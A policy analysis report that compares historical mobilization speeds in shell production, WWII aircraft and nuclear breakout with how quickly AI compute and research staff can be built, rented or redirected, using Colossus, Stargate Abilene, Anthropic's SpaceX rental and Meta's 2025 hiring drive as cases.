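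The Pentagon aimed to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025. In June 2025 officials expected to miss that date by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). But output had been stuck at 40,000 a month for almost a year, and in July Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that the army had moved its target to spring 2026. The army missed that target too. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (July 2026) put March output at only 36,000.

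Shell output had risen about 2.6-fold in 49 months. In the 49 months from February 1940 to March 1944, monthly aircraft output rose 35-fold. The comparison is harsh, since the United States was not fighting in Ukraine and never reorganized its economy around the war. The European Union had similar trouble. It promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024 but had delivered only about half of them by then.

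Most of the American delay came from one stage of production. A metalworking plant forges the empty shell body, and another plant fills it with explosive. The filling plants have expanded faster, so metal parts set the limit. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for each metalworking plant:

| Plant | Planned monthly output | Output in March 2026 |
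|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

(The actual rates add up to more than 36,000, a difference that Breaking Defense does not explain.)

The army awarded the contract for the Mesquite plant in late 2022, less than a year after the invasion. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, bought equipment designed for the M107, a shell from 1958, and tried to adapt it to the newer M795 (Army Times, 2026). Officials knew that nobody had shown the equipment could meet American specifications. The company missed its first milestones within seven months. The plant cost the army $469 million and opened in 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made any usable parts.

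The army now plans for only 20,000 shells a month from Mesquite, and expects new suppliers to provide another 9,000 a month by December 2028. The other three plants together could reach only 71,000 a month even if they all met their targets.

The supplier base is also thin. The government has only one plant that makes howitzer barrels, and *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (Peck, 2026) reported in October that the army was looking for more manufacturers because the plant could not keep up. Explosives and propellants have also limited production. In *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, an army official told Roaten that starting to produce them took a long time even when the money was available. Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026* reported that an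 army spokesman also blamed supply chains and raw materials for the delay.

### Conditions that made mobilization fast

American industry's great advantage in 1940 was its idle capacity. Unemployment was still 10.9 percent that May, and most aircraft factories had recently been running little more than one shift a day. In 1938 the industry made fewer than 4,000 planes, though the Air Corps estimated, probably optimistically, that existing plants could have made 15,000. Shell makers had no comparable slack in 2022. AI followers may not have much either, because most of the world's AI chips are already being used for other work. To mobilize those chips, a government would have to take them from their current users, much as the American government cut back car production in 1942.

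Existing designs saved time when the production process was also proven. In the spring of 1940 the Air Corps let Britain and France buy its latest models, including the B-17 and B-24, and companies could enlarge factories whose workers already knew how to make them. The M795 shell was also an established design, but the Mesquite plant used a new process to make it.

The wartime program had so many factories that it could also withstand the failure of some. One plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and produced only two planes before the war ended, with little effect on total production. By contrast, the army's shell program relied on the Mesquite plant for almost a third of its planned output.

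A company with orders for only a year or two has little reason to invest in a plant that needs three years to reach full output. The aircraft makers' tax demands in 1940 reflected the fear that orders would not last, and the government responded by taking on most of the risk. The Pentagon has been less clear about its future needs. *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements. Uncertain demand does not explain Mesquite, however, because the army had paid for the plant there.

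The United States had 19 months between Roosevelt's call and Pearl Harbor. If it had started only when Japan attacked, and taken the same 27 months, it would have reached a rate of 50,000 planes a year in March 1944 instead of August 1942. Wartime urgency would probably have shortened the 27 months somewhat, but even Republic's new fighter factory, one of the faster projects, needed most of a year to deliver its first ten planes.

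## Nuclear latency: states that could build the bomb but have not

A state has nuclear latency if it has the technology to build nuclear weapons but has not built any. Other governments watch closely how near a state is to its first weapon, because a handful of them can change a country's position, while it takes thousands of aircraft or shells to affect a war. The political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark count 31 countries that have had the technology at some time. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) thought latency might spread, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets its members enrich uranium for civilian use under inspection.

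### How breakout time is calculated

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough fissile material for one weapon. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope a bomb needs, but weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent U-235. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium as a gas. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, treats 25 kilograms of U-235 as enough for one bomb, though the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* notes that a design with more high explosive can need somewhat less.

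To estimate breakout time, analysts divide the enrichment work still to do by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. The unit is the separative work unit (SWU):

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, the waste and the feed, and p, w and f are the shares of U-235 in each. Richer feed takes less work to enrich, so a state can shorten its breakout time by stockpiling enriched uranium as well as by adding machines.

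Negotiators used such estimates in the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Before the agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium and a breakout time of two or three months. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen the breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

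That much gas contains only about 7 kilograms of U-235, so Iran would have had to make up the rest from natural uranium. If the waste still contains 0.3 percent U-235, one bomb's worth of material takes about 4,480 SWU. For 5,060 machines to do this in a year, each has to perform about 0.9 SWU. At that rate, the starting material makes a great difference:

| Starting material | Work for one bomb's worth | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
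|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.5 percent, plus natural uranium | 4,480 SWU | 12 months |
| 1,300 kg of gas at 3.5 percent | 1,510 SWU | 4 months |
| 49 kg of uranium at 60 percent | 62 SWU | 5 days |

(The last two rows assume an operator in a hurry, who leaves 0.7 and 20 percent U-235 in the waste. They also ignore the time needed to rearrange the machines.)

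Uranium enriched to 60 percent has therefore already undergone almost 99 percent of the enrichment work that a bomb requires. Stockpiles of less enriched uranium also shorten breakout time. Harvard's Belfer Center warned that if Iran kept adding about 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month, its breakout time would fall to half a year even with no new centrifuges. If the stockpile is fixed, breakout time depends only on the centrifuges. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that a four-week breakout would require 13 times the permitted enrichment capacity.

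Critics of the agreement objected that Iran would also use the roughly 14,000 centrifuges it could keep as spares. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepted this but noted that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of machines takes considerable time. The spares were latent capacity that would take time to mobilize, much like chips that do not yet have a building or electricity. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* adds that many published figures are worst cases and depend on assumptions about things inspectors do not report.

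### From material to a weapon

When breakout time ends, a state has enough enriched uranium for a bomb but still has to build one. Technicians have to convert the uranium gas to metal, shape the metal into a core and build an explosive package that compresses the core evenly. A weapon that fits on a missile takes further engineering. A state can do some of this work in advance, but it cannot make the core until it has the enriched uranium.

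Building a weapon can take much longer than enriching the uranium for it. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to do both, as Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026. By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If enriching enough for one bomb would have taken days or a few weeks, most of the estimated time was for building the weapon.

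### Whether latency brings influence

In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that an attack on Yugoslavia would lead it to arm itself with nuclear weapons. The country had a small plant for separating plutonium outside Belgrade. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, opens the first chapter of his book with this threat. The chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), names three ways in which a state without nuclear weapons might still deter others:

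- Proliferation: it can threaten to build the bomb if others treat it badly.
- Delayed attack: if attacked, it can build a bomb and retaliate later.
- Doubt: an enemy cannot be sure that it does not already have one.

Deterrence also requires the other side to believe that it will be safe if it leaves the state alone, and a state that seems bound to build a bomb anyway cannot give that assurance.

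Fuhrmann tested the theory with a database of countries that built plants able to make bomb material from 1939 to 2012. *Reaping Rewards*, the main statistical chapter of his book *Influence Without Arms*, examines how fatal military disputes, international crises, other countries' foreign policy preferences, and deployments of American troops changed after a country first became latent. Focusing on the start of latency brings the study closer to an experiment than a simple comparison of latent countries with others would be. The book concludes that latency strengthens deterrence and increases influence but can also trigger conflict and arms races. The effects depend largely on whether a latent state shows restraint. According to NSI's summary of a 2025 talk by Fuhrmann, also titled *Influence Without Arms*, rivals are more likely to adopt favorable policies toward latent states that hold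 back, while states that actively pursue weapons face entrenched opposition and sometimes preventive strikes.

*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". It compares several measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes. Latent states were no less likely than others to be the targets of military disputes. They were more likely to start disputes, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them.

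Both sides accept that latency can lead to conflict but disagree about whether it also protects the states that have it. They may disagree partly because a single average for all latent states combines quiet programs with alarming ones. Countries also tend to seek latency when they already feel threatened, which would make it look less protective than it is. Fuhrmann's design handles that problem better, but it still relies on a few dozen countries, each of which became latent for its own reasons. Mehta and Whitlark predicted that latency would do more harm than good to Iran's economy and security after the 2015 agreement, and that forecast has held up well.

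*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It studies countries that used the threat of proliferation to win concessions from Washington and finds a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A country far from a bomb has little to threaten with, and one close to having one has trouble convincing anyone that it will stop.

Japan has remained a latent nuclear state for decades. Since 1967 its policy has been not to possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them on its territory, and it accepts IAEA inspections. It also owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, mostly stored in Britain and France. The 8 to 9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. Other governments take this capacity into account. China complained about the stockpile at the United Nations in 2015. The next year Joe Biden, then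 the American vice president, said he had urged Xi Jinping to put pressure on North Korea, arguing that Japan could go nuclear almost overnight. He was exaggerating, but his account shows the United States using Japan's latent capacity to press China. It is harder to say how much latency adds to Japan's own security, because Japan is also allied with the United States.

### The Soviet bomb and the American window

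After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the heads of the Soviet atomic project, "Provide the bomb – it will remove a great danger from us." The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first US test in July 1945.

Most American forecasts overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project, expected it to take up to 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science advisers, had guessed three or four years in 1944, but their view did not prevail. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

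Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb, and they copied it closely. Historians usually estimate that spying saved them a year or two. They still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium, and the stolen design did little to shorten that work.

The United States could not have made full use of its nuclear monopoly, because it had mobilized very little of its nuclear potential. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. A leader benefits less from a temporary lead if it spends much of that time building up its capabilities.

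### Attacks on states that come close

Some Americans argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union before 1949, but the United States never launched one. Weaker states have been attacked. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. IDSA's *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor* notes that neither was yet operating.

Iran was much closer to a bomb. The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018, and Iran responded by running more centrifuges and enriching uranium well past the agreement's limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Nonpro Archive's *Live Situation Briefing* (2025) noted that Iran would probably also have to convert the material to metal. Israel attacked on June 13, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 21. Both countries attacked Iran's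 latent capacity without waiting for proof that it had decided to build a bomb, and the IAEA has said that it saw no evidence of a structured weapons program.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but did much less damage to the stockpile. About half of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, which are too deep for even the largest American conventional bomb to reach, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026). American agencies raised their estimate of the time Iran would need for a weapon by about six months, from 3–6 months to 9–12 months.

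On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) records that they named the nuclear program among their targets. Most of the American strikes, however, hit conventional forces, military industry and the leadership. Slattery and colleagues reported that the intelligence estimate had not changed after two months of war. The true delay may be longer, because Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, told Slattery and colleagues that knowledge cannot be bombed but "know-how certainly can be destroyed".

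The attackers also lost much of their ability to see what Iran is doing. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never visited the plant. In November 2026 the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran could also have made centrifuges after 2021 that it did not install at the sites inspectors visited. Even 500 IR-1 centrifuges could enrich one bomb's worth of 60 percent uranium in about seven weeks.

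Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Its security chief has refused to send the uranium abroad, and members of its parliament are debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). The strikes delayed a possible Iranian bomb, but they also strengthened Iran's case for building one.

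### What carries over to AI

A trained model resembles highly enriched uranium in that most of the work of making it is already done. A spy who steals a model's weights gets the finished product, whereas Fuchs could pass on only a design. The theft does not provide the chips needed to run the model widely.

Visible mobilization is dangerous in AI, as it is with nuclear weapons. Large data centers are hard to hide and easy to bomb, and a leader that saw a rival building them during a takeoff might act before they were ready. So far the United States has used milder means, such as the November 2026 rule that ended Moonshot's deal in Indonesia. Followers could also threaten to sabotage a leader. A follower is probably safer if it builds early and for ordinary commercial reasons, before anyone sees its data centers as a bid for power.

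Breakout time has no good equivalent in AI. The IAEA can define how much uranium one bomb requires, but nobody has defined how much AI capacity would make a country safe. No agency inspects the world's chips and models, so the leading country would know less about a follower's progress than the IAEA knew about Iran's before June 2025.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how much capability a country needs to deter a stronger one. A few nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger country because each could destroy a city and the stronger side cannot be sure of stopping them all. It is disputed whether a small amount of AI capacity can also deter. It might, if a few hundred copies of a capable model could find a way to cripple an enemy's power grid or design a dangerous pathogen, since the damage would not depend on who had more chips. But a leader with a better model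 and a hundred times as many copies could look for the same weaknesses and repair them first. If defense works that way, a follower needs a substantial fraction of the leader's mobilized compute to deter it.

China and several other followers have nuclear weapons, which give them some protection from an AI leader however few chips they have. That protection would weaken if the leader could use AI to find their missiles and submarines or to disable their command systems.

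## Colossus and Stargate Abilene: how fast computing capacity can be built or rented

A follower short of compute can build a data center, or it can take over chips that already work for someone else. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running in 2024, about four months after work began on the site. Two years later, Anthropic rented the whole data center, by then much larger, and expected to have all of it within a month. (SpaceX acquired xAI in the meantime, and the laboratory now goes by SpaceXAI.)

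### What xAI's 122 days include

According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built its Colossus data center in 122 days after hearing that it would take 24 months. Satellite images and company statements broadly support the figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first site work to April 24, 2024, the first 25,000 working chips to August 11, and the full 100,000 to September 2, 131 days after the start. Installing the chips took little of that time. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia's account, cited in Lockwood's notes on supercomputers.

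xAI says it doubled Colossus from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in 92 days, but Epoch AI dates the completion to February 2025, 168 days after Colossus reached 100,000. xAI may have counted only the days until it had installed the chips, before all of them worked.

xAI saved a lot of time by starting with a building, a vacant factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. R&D World reports that the site had only 15 megawatts (MW) of power at first, about a tenth of what 100,000 chips needed. To avoid waiting for the grid, xAI leased generators, along with a quarter of the mobile cooling equipment in the United States. At most four projects of that size could have done the same at once.

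City officials also approved the project quickly, which caused alarm in Memphis because the local utility expected Colossus to use up to 150 MW of power and a million gallons of cooling water a day (Fortune, 2024). xAI at first ran the gas turbines without pollution controls or Clean Air Act permits by classifying them as temporary, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). A government in a crisis could grant such exemptions deliberately, but people nearby would be exposed to the pollution. Willison mentions credible reports that link the site to a rise in hospital admissions.

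The 122 days exclude several slow steps. They don't include the time Nvidia and its suppliers needed to make the chips, which xAI had already secured, or the time needed to raise the money, about $5.3 billion for the first 100,000 chips by Epoch AI's estimate. Permanent power came much later. The second substation was still not quite connected in March 2025, and satellite images first showed the third one connected in February 2026, 22 months after work began. Colossus had grown to 276,000 H100e by then, but its full power supply had taken almost as long as the 24 months xAI was told to expect for the original project. Epoch AI also estimates that Colossus lost about a quarter of its computing power for several weeks in fall 2025, while xAI replaced the temporary air-cooled chillers with cooling towers.

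### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion program by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centers for OpenAI. Its first site, in Abilene, Texas, is a better guide than Colossus to how long a new data center takes to build, because the builder, Crusoe, started on open land.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, says OpenAI energized the first 147 MW at Abilene in 13 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the start of land clearing at the end of May 2024 and the full operation of the first building in late September 2025, 16 months later. Both figures can be right, because Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025, the thirteenth month, and then needed about three months to install and start about 50,000 chips.

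Abilene started slowly but overtook Colossus because it had room for eight such buildings:

| Months since site work began | Colossus 1 (H100e) | Abilene (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 16 | 276,000 | 127,000 |
| 19 | 276,000 | 255,000 |
| 24 | 276,000 | 509,000 |

By November 2026, after 29 months, Abilene had reached about 1 million H100e, although Epoch AI inferred the completion of the last two buildings from the pace of the earlier ones.

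Even Abilene had advantages that many sites lack. A 200 MW substation had been there since 2022, and builders expanded it in 2024, which gave the first two buildings enough power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that the project received its initial permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying.

The later Stargate sites will probably take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five that began construction between mid-2025 and early 2026, and projects that all five will be complete in late 2028, after about three years. At least three of the seven American sites will burn gas on site to avoid long waits for grid connections. Together, the seven sites should eventually hold about 20 million H100e, as much computing capacity as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

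### Typical construction times

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a large operator would typically need to start running chips in a new 100 MW AI data center:

- United Arab Emirates: 22 months
- United States: 24 months
- Britain: 34 months
- South Korea: 40 months
- Germany: 42 months

The American estimate of 24 months is based on data centers that Epoch AI tracks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 23, dropped three that had no start date, and averaged the time from the announcement or first site work to first operation. Sites that mainly generated their own power took 13 months on average, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, then averaged them, because queues for grid connections have grown and Epoch AI may tend to track unusually large and fast projects. They also treated Colossus as unrepresentative.

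The estimates for other countries rest more on judgment because there were fewer projects to compare, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in them. The Emirati figure also does not account for the war with Iran, which delays Emirati construction by six months to a year in the paper's scenarios.

All five estimates leave out planning and land permits, which can take years before construction starts. The data center company Colt began operating a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues counted only about three and a half years each for Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai when they estimated times for India. The estimates also stop when the first chips start running, and the paper assumes another year before the whole 100 MW is in use.

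The leaders' sites keep growing while a follower builds. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for the most computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus held the record with 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus site held it with about 760,000 in May 2026. Suppose a follower sets out to match the record and needs the typical American 24 months. If the trend continues, the record will meanwhile rise about elevenfold:

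2^(24 ÷ 7) ≈ 10.8

The follower would finish with less than a tenth of the new record. The sites that companies had planned by June 2026 imply slightly slower growth, with the record doubling roughly every eight months to reach about 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. Even at that pace, the record would rise about sevenfold in 24 months. A follower can partly compensate by spreading its compute over several sites, though training a very large model is easier at a single site.

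More money would not necessarily speed up construction much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American data center about $550 million, which is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled. Companies therefore already have a strong incentive to build quickly, and the remaining delays come largely from permits, grid connections and scarce equipment such as transformers and turbines.

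Governments can do more about those. The Texas grid connects new projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States, because it lets generators connect before transmission upgrades are complete and reduces their output when lines would overload. Grids also have much latent capacity, since engineers design them for peaks that rarely occur. The Carnegie paper cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could supply another 110 gigawatts (GW) of data centers if those centers cut their demand 1 percent of the time. That is about 12 times the combined planned capacity of all seven Stargate sites.

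### Anthropic rents Colossus

Anthropic needed more compute in early 2026 because it had underestimated its growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). Like Moonshot a few months later, Anthropic had to limit its customers' usage.

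Unlike Moonshot, Anthropic could rent a very large data center at short notice. On May 6, its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement to use all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 chips, "within the month". Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100e in May and, in a more detailed count in June, at 276,000. Even the lower figure would add almost a quarter to the computing capacity Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

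SpaceX's filing for its public share offering, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a slightly longer schedule, with capacity increasing during May and June at a reduced fee and the full price of $1.25 billion a month applying after that. By the time of the filing, the deal also included part of Colossus 2, a newer and larger data center nearby. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said on May 20 that the company would scale up there throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 by June 1, based on Anthropic's announcement rather than direct observation. Anthropic therefore probably began using Colossus 1 about four weeks after signing and had the deal's full capacity within eight. xAI had taken 15 months to build Colossus 1 to that size.

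The negotiations seem to have been short too. On the day of the announcement, Musk said he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff. Anthropic doubled some of its usage limits the same day, before most of the new chips could have been running, and credited the SpaceX agreement along with its other recent deals. The newly built capacity in those other deals will take longer. Amazon is to provide nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, and Google's 5 GW will start to arrive only in 2027.

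A second rental took somewhat longer. Google agreed on June 5 to rent capacity from SpaceX. According to the filing quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, the capacity increases through September and the full fee of $920 million a month starts in October. The deal covers about 110,000 chips, half as many as Colossus 1 holds, so the size of a rental does not determine how long the transfer takes.

Several conditions made the transfer of Colossus 1 easy. SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it poorly suited to training, according to a Tom's Hardware report listed in PulseAugur's *Anthropic leases SpaceX's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer for inference capacity*, but Anthropic wanted it mainly for inference. Anthropic could also use the chips available there, because it runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. A follower whose software works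 on only one kind of chip would have fewer data centers to choose from.

The deal may have harmed some of SpaceXAI's customers. The night before the announcement, the company gave about two weeks' notice that it would shut down several Grok models. One customer, SpeechMap, had just spent time and money moving its work to one of them. Willison wonders whether these models had been running on Colossus 1, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed this.

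Anthropic is paying a high price to get computing capacity quickly. Its rent is $15 billion a year, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). One year's rent is more than the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates it cost to build and equip Colossus 1, though the rent also covers part of Colossus 2.

Anthropic also has limited control over what it rents. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so a takeoff that lasted longer than three months would give SpaceX time to take the chips back. Musk has said publicly that SpaceX reserves the right to reclaim them if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison takes this to mean that Musk would judge whether it had. SpaceX owns a competing laboratory, so it would have the strongest reason to end the agreement when compute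 mattered most.

### How much compute could change hands

Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some of that capacity had not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers with the most computing capacity were using 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the higher estimate and 51 percent of the lower. Epoch AI concludes that these developers' share was probably under half.

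That left between 6 and 10 million H100e for everyone else. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but the other users include smaller AI developers and companies that run open-weight models. Some of the chips run systems that choose posts and advertisements, and some are used for work on images, biology and robotics.

Companies could redirect part of this capacity without anyone else's permission. Google had about 4 million H100e in operation, so it could more than double Google DeepMind's compute by taking chips from its cloud customers and its other products. Anthropic is one of those customers, so a leader that also rents out chips could strengthen itself and weaken a follower with the same decision. Meta has a similar reserve. According to outside estimates in mid-2025, it used about half of its AI chips to select content and advertisements, though it has probably moved some of them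 to its AI laboratory since then.

A government order could redirect even more capacity. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about three-quarters of high-performance AI compute was in the United States. Washington could therefore redirect most of the world's AI chips by giving orders to five companies. No other government comes close. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total, not counting smuggled chips. The European Union had less than 5 percent on its territory.

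Requisition would therefore help some followers much more than others. If the leader were an American company that the government wanted to restrain, officials could give its American rivals millions of H100e within months. If the leader had the government's support, requisition would widen its lead over every foreign follower.

The Defense Production Act already lets the US government put some customers ahead of others for goods in short supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss using it for power equipment but advise against it in most cases, because officials directing supply in such a fast-moving industry could easily make mistakes. Taking working chips away from paying customers would be a much more drastic use of government power than moving a data center up the queue for transformers.

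It would also displace a lot of work, because little compute is idle. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and the price of renting chips had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year. Social media companies could probably manage for a few months with cruder recommendations. A hospital or software company that relied on a model would have more trouble. The smaller AI developers that lost their chips might include other followers. If the leading developers moved chips from customers to research, they would also cut the revenue that pays for new chips.

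Redirecting new chips would be less disruptive. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and it expects similar growth in 2026. At that rate, the chips arriving over the next year will have twice the computing power of all those already in place. A government could send them to a chosen developer without shutting anything down, although the companies that had ordered them would lose capacity they had planned on.

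The reserve may also shrink. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 80 percent within five years. In a crisis late in that period, other developers would find few chips to rent, and a government that wanted to help a follower would mostly have to take chips from the leaders.

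### A ladder of speeds

The quickest way to add compute is to reassign chips that already work, and the slowest is to make more of them.

| Step | Time | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Reassign working chips | 1 to 4 months to transfer a large data center | Owners who refuse, users who lose service |
| Install delivered chips | 3 weeks to 3 months | Power, cooling and networking |
| Build a site | 4 months in an existing factory, 13 to 16 at Abilene, typically 22 to 42 | Grid connections, permits, equipment |
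| Expand chip and memory production | Years | New factories and the machines to fill them |

Installation has become faster with practice. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. These times assume that the building is already finished. When Epoch AI sees a new roof in a satellite image, it normally allows 150 days for builders to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

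If a takeoff lasted a year, a follower that began a typical data center on the first day would finish too late. It could use only chips it had already received or could take from others, and sites already well under construction. A project like Colossus might still be ready in time if the follower had a suitable building, a government willing to overlook permits, and 100,000 chips on the way.

Chips are the hardest part of computing capacity to arrange, and in 2026 memory became a bottleneck. AI chips need large amounts of memory, and data centers bought so much that other industries ran short.

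Until memory makers expand production, data centers can get more memory only if phone and computer makers get less. A government could speed up this shift by ordering memory makers to supply memory for AI chips first. But the two largest, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, so most followers would have to persuade South Korea's government to give the order.

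## Meta's 2025 hiring drive and the licensing deals: how fast staff can be assembled

Anthropic could use a whole data center about four weeks after signing for it. Researchers can change employers just as quickly, but they leave behind their code, their data and most of their colleagues. In 2025, Meta had plenty of chips but weak models, and it spent billions of dollars on a new research team. The team released its first model about ten months after Meta's biggest hiring deal, and five months later Meta ranked third among the world's AI developers.

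### How Meta assembled the team

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. They were poorly received, and senior staff had been leaving, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). On June 12, Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The investment was larger than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building and equipping Colossus 1. It also gave Meta a 49 percent stake in Scale, according to NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, so not all of it was the price of hiring Wang.

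OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that Meta was offering his employees bonuses of $100 million. His figure should be treated with some caution because he was trying to keep those employees, but other reporting also described very large sums. In *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, Palazzolo and Huang counted two executives and 14 researchers on the team, and expected the researchers to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in bonuses, salaries and shares. The executives, Wang and the former GitHub chief Nat Friedman, had effectively cost billions.

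The hiring was quick. Four OpenAI researchers signed on a single Friday, June 27, according to Gurman and Wagner (2025), in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*. The following Monday, 18 days after the Scale announcement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and named 11 recruits. Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, lists their former employers:

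- OpenAI: 7
- Google DeepMind: 2
- Anthropic: 1
- Sesame, an AI hardware company: 1

Meta therefore took ten of the 11, all experienced researchers, from rival leading developers. More followed in July, including Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI and two researchers from Apple.

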